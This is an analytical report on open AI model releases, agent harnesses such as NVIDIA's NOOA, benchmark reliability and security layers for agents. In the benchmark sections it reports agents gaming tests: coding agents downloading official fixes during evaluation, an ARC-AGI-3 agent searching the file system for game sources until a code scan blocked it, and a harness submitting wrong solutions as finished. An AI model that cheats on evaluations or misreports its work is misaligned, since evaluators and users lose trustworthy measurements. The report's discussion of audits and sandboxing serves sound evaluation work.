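NVIDIA's Nemotron models and the November 2026 releases from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) include more than open releases usually do. Nemotron is a family of models for building agents. Ai2's main release, Olmicro, is a set of five small base models for studying how language models learn.

| Item | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Olmicro |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes; the main text models have 4 billion to 550 billion parameters | Yes; 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters |
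| Base model and checkpoints | Base models, including those for Nano and Lightning | Five base models and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints |
| Pre-training data | More than 10 trillion tokens, with strict limits on the main collections | Yes |
| Post-training data | About 50 million samples, 2 million practice tasks and 55 training environments | Not applicable to base models |
| Training code | Code and recipes | Code and training logs |
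| Evaluation code | Recipes with prompts and scoring rules | Evaluations and their results |
| Licence | OpenMDW-1.1 for Ultra and the 3.5 models; NVIDIA's own licences for most others | Check each repository; the earlier OLMo passed the Open Source Initiative's exercise |
| Record of data sources | Named datasets and technical reports | Users can inspect the data directly |

The Nemotron release is weakest on pre-training data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on the model, reports pre-training on 25 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while NVIDIA has published 10 trillion or more. Developers often train on the same text more than once, so the difference doesn't prove that NVIDIA held data back, but users shouldn't assume that the published text is everything the model learned from.

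The licence terms are a bigger obstacle. NVIDIA licenses the main pre-training collections only for users to train their own AI systems within their own organisations. Users may not pass the data on or keep it for any other purpose. NVIDIA can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, after which users have 14 days to delete every copy. On a plain reading, a researcher who only wants to search the text for leaked test questions has no permission, because searching is not training. Yet one reason NVIDIA gives for choosing Nemotron is that users can inspect where the training data came from. Anyone planning that kind of study should get written permission first.

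The post-training data is much easier to use. NVIDIA offers around 50 datasets under CC-BY, a licence that allows reuse, even commercially, as long as the user credits the source. They cover subjects including mathematics, tool use and finance, and the shop could combine some of them with its own past complaints when it retrains a model.

NVIDIA's model licences are permissive but confusing. OpenMDW, a Linux Foundation licence for models, allows commercial use and does not restrict what users do with a model's output. NVIDIA adopted it with Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026, but kept Nano and Super under its own older licence. Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a classifier that the shop might use as a guardrail, also comes with Google's terms, because NVIDIA built it from Google's Gemma model. NVIDIA's product page describes the models as "truly open source", but its fact sheet contradicts this, because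 the Open Source Initiative has approved neither OpenMDW nor the older Nemotron licence.

The Nano, Super and Ultra downloads also link to their licences on other websites instead of including the text, so the wording could change without any visible change to the model's page. A company that relies on the licence should save a dated copy of the text when it downloads the weights.

Ai2 released Olmicro for people who want to study training. Ai2 points out that researchers often have only a model's final weights, and Pythia, the set of models many of them used to study training, dates from 2023. Olmicro's five models share an architecture and a training recipe, so a researcher can compare sizes without other differences affecting the results. Ai2 has also published shorter experiments with alternative designs. The *Olmicro* collection includes the full training state, so a researcher can resume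 training from any checkpoint with a changed recipe.

oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives an example of what this makes possible. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program scores the results, raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 37.4 to 77.3 per cent. With most models, outsiders would have to guess whether such training taught new mathematics or drew out what the model had already learned. Here they can apply the same training to earlier checkpoints and search the pre-training data for similar problems.

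Olmicro is a poor choice for the shop, though. Its largest model is about 1/200 the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra, and all five are base models, which need further training before they can follow instructions reliably. Olmicro was the first of four releases that Ai2 planned for the week. The others were agents for research, agents for using websites, and a model that handles both images and text.

### What the coalition adds to Nemotron 4

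Nemotron 4 will be harder to check than Nemotron 3 because more companies are contributing to it. Under the March 2026 plan, Mistral and NVIDIA train the base model, and the other members of the Nemotron Coalition help mostly with post-training. In addition to the contributions from Cursor, LangChain, Black Forest Labs and Sarvam, NVIDIA expects Thinking Machines Lab to collaborate on data, Reflection AI to help make the system dependable, and Perplexity to share its experience of developing models.

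Members could also supply training environments, which would suit companies that already run agents for customers. The March plan doesn't assign this work to anyone. Prime Intellect, one of four companies whose logos NVIDIA later added to the coalition's page, is integrating the environments NVIDIA published with Nemotron 3.

A joint model needs a more detailed record of data sources. For example, a member might let NVIDIA train on its customers' coding sessions but not publish them. If the record listed each dataset's supplier and the reason any dataset was withheld, researchers would at least know whom to ask. Without those details, the published data could look complete when it isn't. The record would also show which members had contributed data.

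NVIDIA has promised Nemotron 4 but not yet released it. The summary at the top of its 1 December 2026 announcement is misleading because NVIDIA uses the present tense to claim that Nemotron 4 Super has the highest efficiency in its class and generates text five times faster. In the main text, NVIDIA gives a release date of early 2027 and describes the new architecture only as "slated to" reach that efficiency. These claims are targets until outsiders can run the model. On the same day, NVIDIA also announced Nemotron 3.5 Decision, a current-generation model that makes quick choices for agents.

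### Shared datasets and how alliances vet them

Alliances also publish standalone datasets for members and others to train on. The AI Alliance runs the Open Trusted Data Initiative for this purpose. The alliance's *Open Foundation Models and Datasets* describes the work as cataloguing and managing trustworthy datasets. The alliance also wants to use the initiative to gather time series (measurements repeated over time, such as electricity demand), because good open data of that kind is scarce.

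AI Alliance's *Data and Models* lists a catalogue, software pipelines for validating and processing data, and the Data Prep Kit, but it doesn't explain how the initiative decides that a dataset is trustworthy enough to include. Software can reliably check whether files open correctly, whether entries repeat and whether the publisher has named a licence. It can't easily check whether the publisher had the right to choose that licence. If someone copies product reviews from a website and labels them free to use, the files could still pass all of these checks.

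A listing in the catalogue is therefore a reasonable place to start, but users still need to check the record of sources to find out who collected the data, whether the people in it agreed, what the publisher removed, and whom to contact about a mistake. Without those answers, they can't tell whether the "trusted" label is justified.

### Adapting a model: CrowdStrike and Nemotron Nano

Many users care more about whether they can adapt a model than about how it was made. The security company CrowdStrike adapted Nemotron 3 Nano, and presents the work as support for the Open Secure AI Alliance.

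Security software produces far more alerts than analysts can read, and most of the work is separating attacks from harmless activity. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained Nano to write out its reasoning about an alert and then give a verdict. The alerts came from Windows computers, and human analysts had already labelled them. The training set had 388,336 alerts from eight weeks, the validation set (used to choose settings and track progress) had 59,162 from the next two weeks, and the final test set had 42,686 from the following week. Splitting the data by date was a good choice because a real system always has to classify alerts newer than its training data.

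The training had four stages. First, software searched for better instructions for the model, which raised accuracy on the validation alerts from 62 to 72 per cent. The model then generated its own reasoning, and the team retrained it on the reasoning that reached the right verdict, which raised accuracy to 81.7 per cent. Reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict in the right format and 0 otherwise, raised it to 87.7 per cent on a sample of the validation alerts. Finally, the team trained a second copy of Nano to estimate whether each verdict was right, because the first copy's confidence in its verdict was almost always near total after it had generated its reasoning.

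In an early experiment, the team had already reached about 87.5 per cent accuracy without changing any weights, by searching for instructions using accuracy alone. It rejected those instructions because they had turned into rigid numerical cutoffs, which gave analysts no useful explanation and made the confidence scores less reliable. The later training may therefore have improved the explanations and confidence scores more than the accuracy.

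The system was right 82.6 per cent of the time on the final test. CrowdStrike cares most about the alerts it can close automatically, for which two measures matter. Recall is the share of harmless alerts that the system closes, and precision is the share of closed alerts that were harmless. The new system's recall was 64.8 per cent, compared with 21.8 per cent for a version of Nano trained to give a verdict without reasoning. Recall for real threats, meaning the share that the system could confidently send to the front of the queue, rose from 34.7 to 53.0 per cent.

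In its blog post about the study, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, CrowdStrike presents the figures for harmless alerts as recall at 98 per cent precision. The system reached 98 per cent on the validation alerts, but Khanna and colleagues report that its precision fell to 90.8 per cent on the final test. For every 1,000 harmless alerts, the system would correctly close 648. It would also close about 13 real threats by mistake at 98 per cent precision, and about 66 at 90.8 per cent. The simpler version would close only 218 harmless alerts, but just 4 threats. Khanna and colleagues recommend monitoring the system and recalibrating it regularly, which seems like the minimum before letting it close alerts alone.

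The study also compares Nano with closed models on 1,000 of the test alerts. The best closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 66.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent for Nano before any retraining. CrowdStrike had trained its own system on hundreds of thousands of labelled alerts and gave the closed models no such training. It concludes that specialisation beats scale, but the comparison shows the value of the labels more than any advantage of open models. Open weights did make the project possible, because CrowdStrike's legal rules restricted the team to approved open-weight models.

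An earlier project supports the same reading. CrowdStrike retrained a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model to turn analysts' questions into database searches, and the share of searches that would run rose from 58 to 96 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 94 per cent without retraining. A search that runs can still look for the wrong thing, and the retrained model scored only 2.5 on a five-point scale for meaning. On another page, CrowdStrike credits a 96 per cent result for writing searches to Nemotron Nano, so anyone citing the figure should check which model produced it.

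CrowdStrike needed only some of the eight items for this work: the weights, a licence that allowed commercial use, and NVIDIA's training software. It did not need the pre-training data. A company that wants to adapt a model can therefore accept a less complete release than a researcher who wants to explain one.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Users of open models also give up some capability. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones. It also cited an estimate of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index. Hugging Face's autumn report gives a range of two to five months, according to *Open source* from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI.

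Mozilla based its estimate of a 4.4-month lag on data from the evaluator METR, which measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla found that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the best closed model manages 12-hour tasks, the best open one manages tasks of about 7 hours. The length doubled faster for open models, every 3.9 months, so the gap may be closing, though Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction.

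The lag varies widely around this average, depending on the kind of work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's Sol 88.8. In professional knowledge work, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points (the rating system used in chess), which means Fable 5 would win about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. The gap was wider still for finding several facts in a very long document, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 per cent. The shop could probably use an open model for its complaints without noticing the lag, but a law firm searching thousands of pages of contracts might notice it at once.

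These estimates all cover the strongest open-weight models. Researchers who also need the training data have to choose from a weaker group, since none of the sixteen releases in Mozilla's comparison came with a full data recipe. The largest of Ai2's fully open Olmo 3.1 models has 32 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, though size is only a rough guide to ability.

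## Building and testing an agent on a shared harness

A benchmark for agents always tests a harness along with the model, which is why Nemotron 3 Ultra's scores varied from one harness to another. Companies that want to share agents therefore have a reason to share harnesses too. The Open Secure AI Alliance's first shared harness was NOOA (NVIDIA Object-Oriented Agents), which NVIDIA released as a research preview in July 2026. NVIDIA might well have released it without the alliance.

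Developers usually spread an agent across prompt templates, tool descriptions and workflow files. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) describes NOOA, which lets them write it as a single class in the programming language Python. A class groups data with the functions that work on it, called methods. If a method contains ordinary code, Python runs it. If the developer writes three dots in place of the code, a model does the work each time the program calls the method. The model's instructions come from the method's name, written description, and input and output types.

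### One complaint, step by step

The paper's example is a support agent that could almost belong to the online shop:

| Part of the class | Purpose | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| `order_db` | Gives access to the shop's orders | Nothing; it is data |
| `is_refund_eligible` | Checks that an order arrived no more than 30 days ago | Ordinary code |
| `classify` | Labels a message "refund", "damaged" or "other" | The model, normally in one call |
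| `triage` | Turns a message, a photo and an order into a ticket | The model, in a loop |

A ticket has a kind (one of the same three labels), a priority from 1 to 5 and a summary that the customer can see.

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle attaches a photo, and the order arrived 12 days ago. The shop's program calls `triage`, and the harness builds the model's context. It puts general instructions and a description of the agent's methods first, because they stay the same throughout. The history of the case follows, and anything that changes from turn to turn, such as a to-do list, goes at the end. This arrangement saves money because providers charge less for input that repeats the beginning of an earlier request.

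The harness then calls the model, which can either write Python for the harness to run or return a final result. Here the model might write code that calls `is_refund_eligible` and `classify`. The eligibility check is ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, and in this case the kettle qualifies. For `classify`, the harness pauses `triage` and makes a separate model call, which returns "damaged". The shop could assign a smaller, cheaper model to `classify`. If the Python contains a mistake, such as a misspelled name, the harness passes the error message back and the model can correct the code on its next turn.

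After each step, the harness adds the action and its output to an event history. Variables the model creates last only until `triage` finishes, but changes to the agent's own data or to outside systems, such as the order database, remain.

Eventually the model returns a ticket: damaged, priority 3, "Kettle arrived cracked; customer requests £40 refund". The harness checks it against the declared type. A priority of 9 would fail the check, and the model would get an error message and another turn. This ticket passes, so the shop's program receives it and carries on as it would after any other method call.

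### Six ideas and fourteen other frameworks

Furgale and colleagues describe NOOA as a combination of six ideas. In early July 2026 they looked for the same ideas in the documentation and code of fourteen other frameworks and harnesses. Each one earned full marks for an idea only if the model, and not just the developer, could use it.

| Idea | What it means | Others with full marks |
|---|---|---|
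| Typed input and output | The harness checks what goes into and comes out of each model-run method | 1 |
| Pass by reference | The model works on data by name, without reading all of it | 1 |
| Code as action | The model acts by writing code | 8, of which 6 only with optional or experimental features |
| Programmable loops | Developers and the model can both write loops that run further agents | 6, of which 4 only with optional or experimental features |
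| Explicit state | Lasting information is stored on the agent object as well as in the conversation | 0 |
| Harness functions the model can call | The model can search its history and edit its context | 0 |

NOOA got full marks on all six criteria, which is unsurprising because its own developers chose them. Hugging Face's smolagents came next, with full marks on three. The survey does not cover goose, the framework Block donated to the Agentic AI Foundation. The survey is more useful as a guide to how the frameworks differ than as a ranking, and it will soon be out of date, since several of the features it counts appeared while Furgale and colleagues were conducting it.

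Passing by reference is the idea that most changes how an agent handles data. Most harnesses convert everything to text, so when a tool returns a large table, the whole table enters the context, and the harness usually sends it again with every later call. If the table is 50,000 tokens long and arrives at step 5 of a 28-step task, the model receives it at each of the 23 remaining steps, a total of 1.15 million tokens, unless the harness shortens the history. Caching lowers the price of the repeated tokens but doesn't eliminate it.

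NOOA gives the model a variable's name and a short preview of its value. For a list of 100 numbers, the preview shows the type, the length, and the first and last five entries. The full list stays in the computer's memory, and the model can write code that works through every entry. The model can also store a result under a new name and pass it to another method without reading it.

Suppose the shop wants to know how many of its 20,000 past complaints were about damage, and each complaint is 80 tokens long. Together they come to 1.6 million tokens, several times what many models can take in at once. With NOOA, the model can write a loop that calls `classify` on each complaint and counts the labels. A model still has to read every complaint, but only one per call. If the shop wanted to add up the refunds instead, ordinary code could do it without a model reading the complaints.

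One drawback is that the model may mistake a preview for the full data. Another is that it receives the original object rather than a copy, so an error can do more damage. If the shop's order records can be changed, a faulty line of Python could alter the kettle's delivery date just before `is_refund_eligible` reads it.

### What developers can test and audit

Much of this design makes an agent easier to check. Programmers can test `is_refund_eligible` without a model, by giving it orders that are 29, 30 and 31 days old. Because results are typed, the rest of the shop's software never has to interpret free text. The event history shows what the model ran and what came back, and it remains searchable after the harness condenses it to save space. If a customer complains about a decision, an employee can find the step where it went wrong.

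But a type check covers only the form of an answer. The kettle ticket would also pass if the model gave it the kind "other" and priority 1. The shop's model tends to rate complaints in broken English as less urgent, and those tickets would all pass, as would a summary that revealed another customer's address.

Fixed rules help only if the program always applies them. In the paper's example, the model can call `is_refund_eligible` but doesn't have to. A cautious shop would add code that runs the check again after `triage` returns, using a fresh copy of the order from the database, before considering a refund. The rule that an employee must approve refunds above £25 also belongs in that code, outside the model's control.

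NVIDIA's *Six Agent Harness Capabilities for Higher Model Performance* describes a stricter set of checks, for an agent that looks for security flaws. The code accepts a reported flaw only if the program crashes, the crash matches the report, and the crash happens again when the harness repeats the input. These checks work well because a crash is easy to detect, but the shop has no equally simple test for whether priority 3 is fair.

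A verification stage added to an agent can itself make mistakes. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, added a separate verification stage to a coding agent using GPT-5.4, and its score on 125 tasks fell from 75.2 to 74.4 per cent. The difference is one task, so it may be chance, but in at least one case the verifier approved a repair that failed the benchmark's own tests. On 36 desktop computer tasks, the same kind of addition lowered the score from 41.7 to 33.3 per cent, or by three tasks.

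NOOA's main limitation is that it doesn't contain the model's Python code, which runs in the same process as the agent. It scans the code for hazards first, but NVIDIA warns on the software's download page that these scans are "not a containment boundary", because Python offers too many ways around them. Developers therefore have to run the whole agent inside a sandbox, such as a container or NVIDIA's OpenShell. Furgale and colleagues accept the shared process because it lets the model work on live objects. A sandbox between the model's code and the agent would require them to exchange copies.

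According to the same page, NOOA records a detailed trace of each run by default, but it stops recording without warning if the trace viewer isn't running. A company that needs an audit trail should confirm that the traces exist before relying on them.

### Whether models can use the interface

Models had no training on NOOA, so Furgale and colleagues tested whether they could operate it. They wrote 88 short tests, covering skills such as calling methods, reading previews and recovering from errors, and ran each one five times on ten models. The models passed 97.9 per cent of the 4,400 runs. The weakest, Nemotron 3 Nano, passed 91.6 per cent of its runs. It seems to depend heavily on reasoning before it answers. In a separate comparison, its pass rate was 52.5 per cent without reasoning and 84.8 per cent with it, though neither figure matches the 91.6 per cent in the main results.

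Most of these tests took only one to five turns. In the six hardest groups of tests, which are closer to real work, the pass rate fell to 84.7 per cent. The gap between models also widened, with large models passing 93.9 per cent of those runs and small ones 70.8 per cent.

The hardest test was to label the sentiment of 50 short texts, and only 31 of 50 runs got every label right. In one failed run, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 50 correctly and stored the labels in a variable. It then retyped them as its final answer, against its instructions, and left one out. A list of 49 valid labels still has the right type, so the harness accepted it. A line of code checking the list's length would have caught the error.

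GPT-5.4 Mini failed because the preview showed it only 25 of the 50 texts. It wrote keyword rules to fit those 25 and applied the rules to the rest without reading them. GPT-5.5 passed by printing all 50 texts and labelling them one by one, which defeats the purpose of the preview and would not work for 20,000 complaints.

### Results with the same model

Furgale and colleagues then built a general coding agent in 253 lines of Python and compared it with two open harnesses, OpenCode and PI, using the same models in each. They ran the comparison on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software repair tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks. The GPT-5.5 results below are for the highest reasoning setting.

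| Harness | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 | Tokens per task | SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOOA | 82.2% | 1.1 million | 79.8% | 73.0% |
| OpenCode | 78.6% | 1.3 million | 75.2% | 52.8% |
| PI | 78.2% | 2.2 million | 75.8% | 75.3% |

NVIDIA's claim that NOOA delivers the same performance for half the tokens is true when NOOA is compared with PI, but it used only about 15 per cent fewer tokens than OpenCode.

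On SWE-bench Verified, NOOA solved 411 tasks and OpenCode 393, a lead of 18. Some of that could be luck, since an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance alone would typically move it) is

√(0.822 × 0.178 / 500 + 0.786 × 0.214 / 500) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. The lead is 3.6 points, about 1.4 standard errors, and researchers usually want about 2 before they rule out chance.

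But the runs were not independent samples, because both harnesses attempted the same 500 tasks. A paired comparison sets aside the tasks that both solved or both failed. If NOOA alone solved *a* tasks and OpenCode alone solved *b*, the lead in standard errors is (*a* − *b*) / √(*a* + *b*). The difference *a* − *b* must be 18, but the published scores don't reveal *a* + *b*, which makes all the difference:

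| Tasks that only one harness solved | NOOA only | OpenCode only | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 29 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 84 | 51 | 33 | 2.0 |
| 160 | 89 | 71 | 1.4 |

The results for each task would therefore settle whether the lead is larger than chance would explain. NOOA also beat both rivals on SWE-bench Verified with both models at every reasoning setting, which is some evidence that the lead isn't just chance, though these comparisons all reuse the same tasks. Its lead over OpenCode was 8 points when GPT-5.5 did no reasoning and 3.6 points at the highest setting, so a good harness may partly make up for a model that plans less.

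Results on Terminal-Bench were less consistent. PI beat NOOA in two of the five configurations, including the one in the table. Furgale and colleagues write that more reasoning improved all three harnesses, yet OpenCode's score with GPT-5.5 fell from 60.7 to 52.8 per cent between the high and highest settings. They attribute many of OpenCode's failures to stopping too early. OpenCode ends a task whenever the model replies without using a tool, and 77 per cent of its failed runs with GPT-5.5 ended within ten steps. NOOA's agent can't finish until it supplies evidence and a command for verifying its work.

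Furgale and colleagues also quote SWE-bench scores of 88.7 per cent for OpenAI's Codex harness and 80.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Code. NOOA therefore beat two particular open harnesses, but specialised products still scored higher.

SWE-bench Verified was already losing its value when these results came out. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* warned that models had increasingly seen the benchmark's material in training. OpenAI had also audited the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4 per cent of those had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, more than four times NOOA's lead. By September, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the best models were scoring 96 to 97 per cent with a simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, and the company had stopped running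 the test on new models. With so little room for improvement, the benchmark can no longer show much about harnesses.

### Finding flaws and playing unfamiliar games

CyberGym gives an agent a program's source code and a description of a known security flaw, and the agent must write an input that makes the program crash. With GPT-5.5, NOOA solved 86.8 per cent of the tasks and OpenAI's Codex 64.9 per cent. Codex reached 83.5 per cent in a run where it had internet access and instructions for submitting answers in the required format. The two effects can't be separated, but the instructions may explain much of the original gap. Two other systems beat NOOA, one with a different model and the other with Microsoft's own.

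An agent with internet access can look up published explanations of known flaws, so NVIDIA blocked the network for NOOA's runs and used a set of rules to search the logs for signs of cheating. In early trials for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), coding agents with web access downloaded the official repair in 71 per cent of SWE-bench Verified runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Furgale and colleagues don't mention a network block in their account of NOOA's SWE-bench runs.

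ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in an unfamiliar grid game without telling it the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. Furgale and colleagues gave each agent a page of advice to write a small program predicting what each move would do, and to correct the program when a prediction failed. The agents also had NOOA's memory system, which stores notes that the model writes and later retrieves.

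With GPT-5.5, this setup scored 50.2 per cent on the 25 public games. It scored 11.8 points lower, at 38.4 per cent, when plain text files replaced the memory system. This is one of the paper's cleaner results because the model, games and advice stayed the same, although each version ran only once. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the full setup scored 85.1 per cent, so changing the model raised the score about three times as much as adding the memory system did.

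ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had measured a score of 13.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same games without NVIDIA's harness. Furgale and colleagues call the ratio a 6.4-fold "harness effect", but add that the two tests had different budgets and that the comparison is only indicative.

The team also blocked internet access, hid the games' names and kept each game's source code out of reach so that the agents couldn't look up solutions. Eighteen audits of the GPT-5.5 agents found no leaks in 13,335 logs. One agent tried to search the file system, but NOOA's code scan stopped it. The team knew of a way to get past that scan, but no agent used it. They had also set the operating system's permissions to protect the source code if one did.

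NVIDIA later did better with a different harness, AVO, which also has a long-term memory and adds a supervisor that steps in when the agent gets stuck. With Claude Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100, whereas ARC Prize had reported about 30 per cent for the same model. NVIDIA cautions that the reasoning settings and test conditions differed, so the 70-point gap does not measure what AVO contributed. It also notes that another harness, VISTA, completed the same levels with Claude Opus 5 in 7,542 actions, compared with AVO's 6,624. The model probably needs some kind of help with memory and planning to finish every game, but since it did so with two quite different harnesses, that help probably does not have to come from AVO.

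### How much harness choice moves scores

These results come from NVIDIA, which wants developers to adopt its framework. Independent researchers have found smaller effects on scores when all the harnesses are mature products.

Liu and Han ran the most careful of these tests. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated runs with nothing changed to measure how much scores vary by chance. On 45 hard repair tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks in the median comparison. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13 per cent, while switching the model changed 26 per cent. No harness was best for every model.

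Their results also show how easily a single run can mislead. In the first run on a larger set of 445 tasks, with one DeepSeek model, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference in a paired test. Averaged over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Liu and Han estimate that one run of each harness on 445 tasks will reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more, which is more than NOOA's 3.6-point lead over OpenCode.

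Some pairings of harness and model did make a large difference. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it stopped when a reply hit the length limit, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to continue. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. A company choosing a harness therefore needs to test it with the model it plans to use.

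Two other benchmarks support the finding that harnesses have small average effects. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), task difficulty explained 32 per cent of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, the choice of model 2.7 per cent, and the choice of harness 0.3 per cent. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, reports that each harness moved scores by less than one point on average, while the models' averages were up to 27.2 points apart.

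*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. On the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, for example, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness, but Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when run in Claude Code instead. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in one harness and 34 per cent in another.

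Differences that large are unlikely to be chance, but they may partly reflect how well each harness suited the test. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a complete one. Zhang and colleagues say an experiment varying both models and harnesses could prove them wrong if models accounted for more of the variation than harnesses did. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* comes close to that experiment, and its result counts against their claim. *InfoOrgBench* is weaker evidence because the claim is about models of similar ability, and it includes some much smaller ones.

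Harness choice probably matters most when one harness lacks something the task requires, such as a memory for long games or a way to submit answers. Models also seem to depend less on the harness as they improve. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), scores on SWE-bench ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent across harnesses with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.

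Small samples can exaggerate all of these effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved one model's score by 27 points on a set of 15 customer service tasks. That is a difference of only four tasks, and repeating an identical run with another model changed its result by two tasks.

Harnesses have a clearer effect on cost. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as goose, though their success rates were within 8 points of each other. Part of that gap may come from differences in how the harnesses count tokens. Liu and Han calculated prices and found that the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model, but under 10 per cent more with another. An evaluator with a fixed budget can make fewer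 attempts with an expensive harness, which could lower the measured ability.

Harnesses can also change the way an agent fails. In Vats and Golev's tests, goose usually stopped when it was stuck. In 14 of 100 runs, OpenHands, another open harness, submitted a wrong solution as if it were finished, which the other two harnesses never did. In the shop, an agent that stops leaves the complaint for an employee to settle, while one that submits a wrong solution could send a refund to the wrong person.

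### Publishing the harness with the score

Safety evaluations often test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding security flaws. On CyberGym, GPT-5.5 would have looked considerably less capable to someone who tested it only in plain Codex. A low score in one harness is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, particularly if someone else could give it better tools. A high score is stronger evidence that it has the ability, provided the agent didn't look up the answers.

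Evaluators should publish the harness along with the score, so that readers can tell what the score measures and other researchers can repeat the test. They should include the exact versions of the model and harness, the prompts and tools, the limits on time and tokens, and whether the agent had internet access. Results for each task allow paired comparisons, and repeated runs show how much of a difference is due to chance. NVIDIA has published NOOA's code, capability tests and benchmark agents, which cover much of this list.

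The right harness depends on the question. To compare models, an evaluator can run them all in the same harness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), does this with a simple command-line harness called Terminus-2 and explains the setup in an appendix. This is fair in one sense, but it may favour models that suit that harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing models in several. It measured how consistently different harnesses ranked the same models, and the scores ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another (higher is more consistent), with wide margins of error. To judge whether a particular product is safe, the evaluator should test the model in the harness that the product uses.

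Even a published harness goes out of date. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that the group significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so a model's score from January may not be comparable with another's from March. Popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. A report that names only "Claude Code" or "NOOA" could therefore refer to any of hundreds of versions.

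## Combining shared protocols and security tools around an agent

A harness runs an agent, but an organisation also has to prove the agent's identity, limit what it may change, contain its code, record its actions and recover when something breaks. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance have contributed separate tools for all of these jobs. The alliance had announced no integrated platform or reference architecture at its launch, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), so users have to combine the tools themselves.

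Suppose the online shop agrees to replace the cracked kettle, and the customer replies that she has moved house. The agent now has to change the delivery address in her customer record. This is a routine request, but a thief trying to redirect other people's parcels would make the same one.

| Layer | Question it answers | Example tool | Contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which program is asking? | SPIFFE/SPIRE | HPE, among others |
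| Permission | May it change this record? | Cedar | Amazon |
| Connection | How does the request reach the customer database? | Model Context Protocol | Anthropic |
| Runtime | What else can the agent reach? | OpenShell | NVIDIA |
| Log | What did the agent do, and why? | ADR | Uber |
| Recovery | What happens if it crashes halfway? | LangGraph | LangChain |

### Loading the model

Before any request arrives, the shop has to load a model downloaded from someone else. Developers used to share weights mostly in Python's "pickle" format, which can contain code that the computer runs when it opens the file. Someone who tampered with a file could take over the shop's machine before the model produced any output.

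Hugging Face's Safetensors format has no place for such instructions. The file starts with a short header that gives the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loading software copies into memory.

Safetensors removes a whole class of attack by storing model weights without code, which they never needed. A scanner for pickle files has to recognise every new trick. Safetensors doesn't protect against a model that someone has trained to misbehave, and the shop still has to check the separate Python files that come with some models. The other layers are harder to secure because an agent must be able to act to be useful.

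### Following one change of address

**Identity.** SPIFFE is a standard for naming programs, and SPIRE is software that issues proof of those names. When the shop's agent starts, a SPIRE component on the same machine checks details from the operating system, such as the agent's account and container. If they match what the shop registered, SPIRE issues a signed certificate that expires after an hour by default. The customer database can then check the signature before accepting a connection. This is what TechRepublic's *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* means by verifying agents cryptographically.

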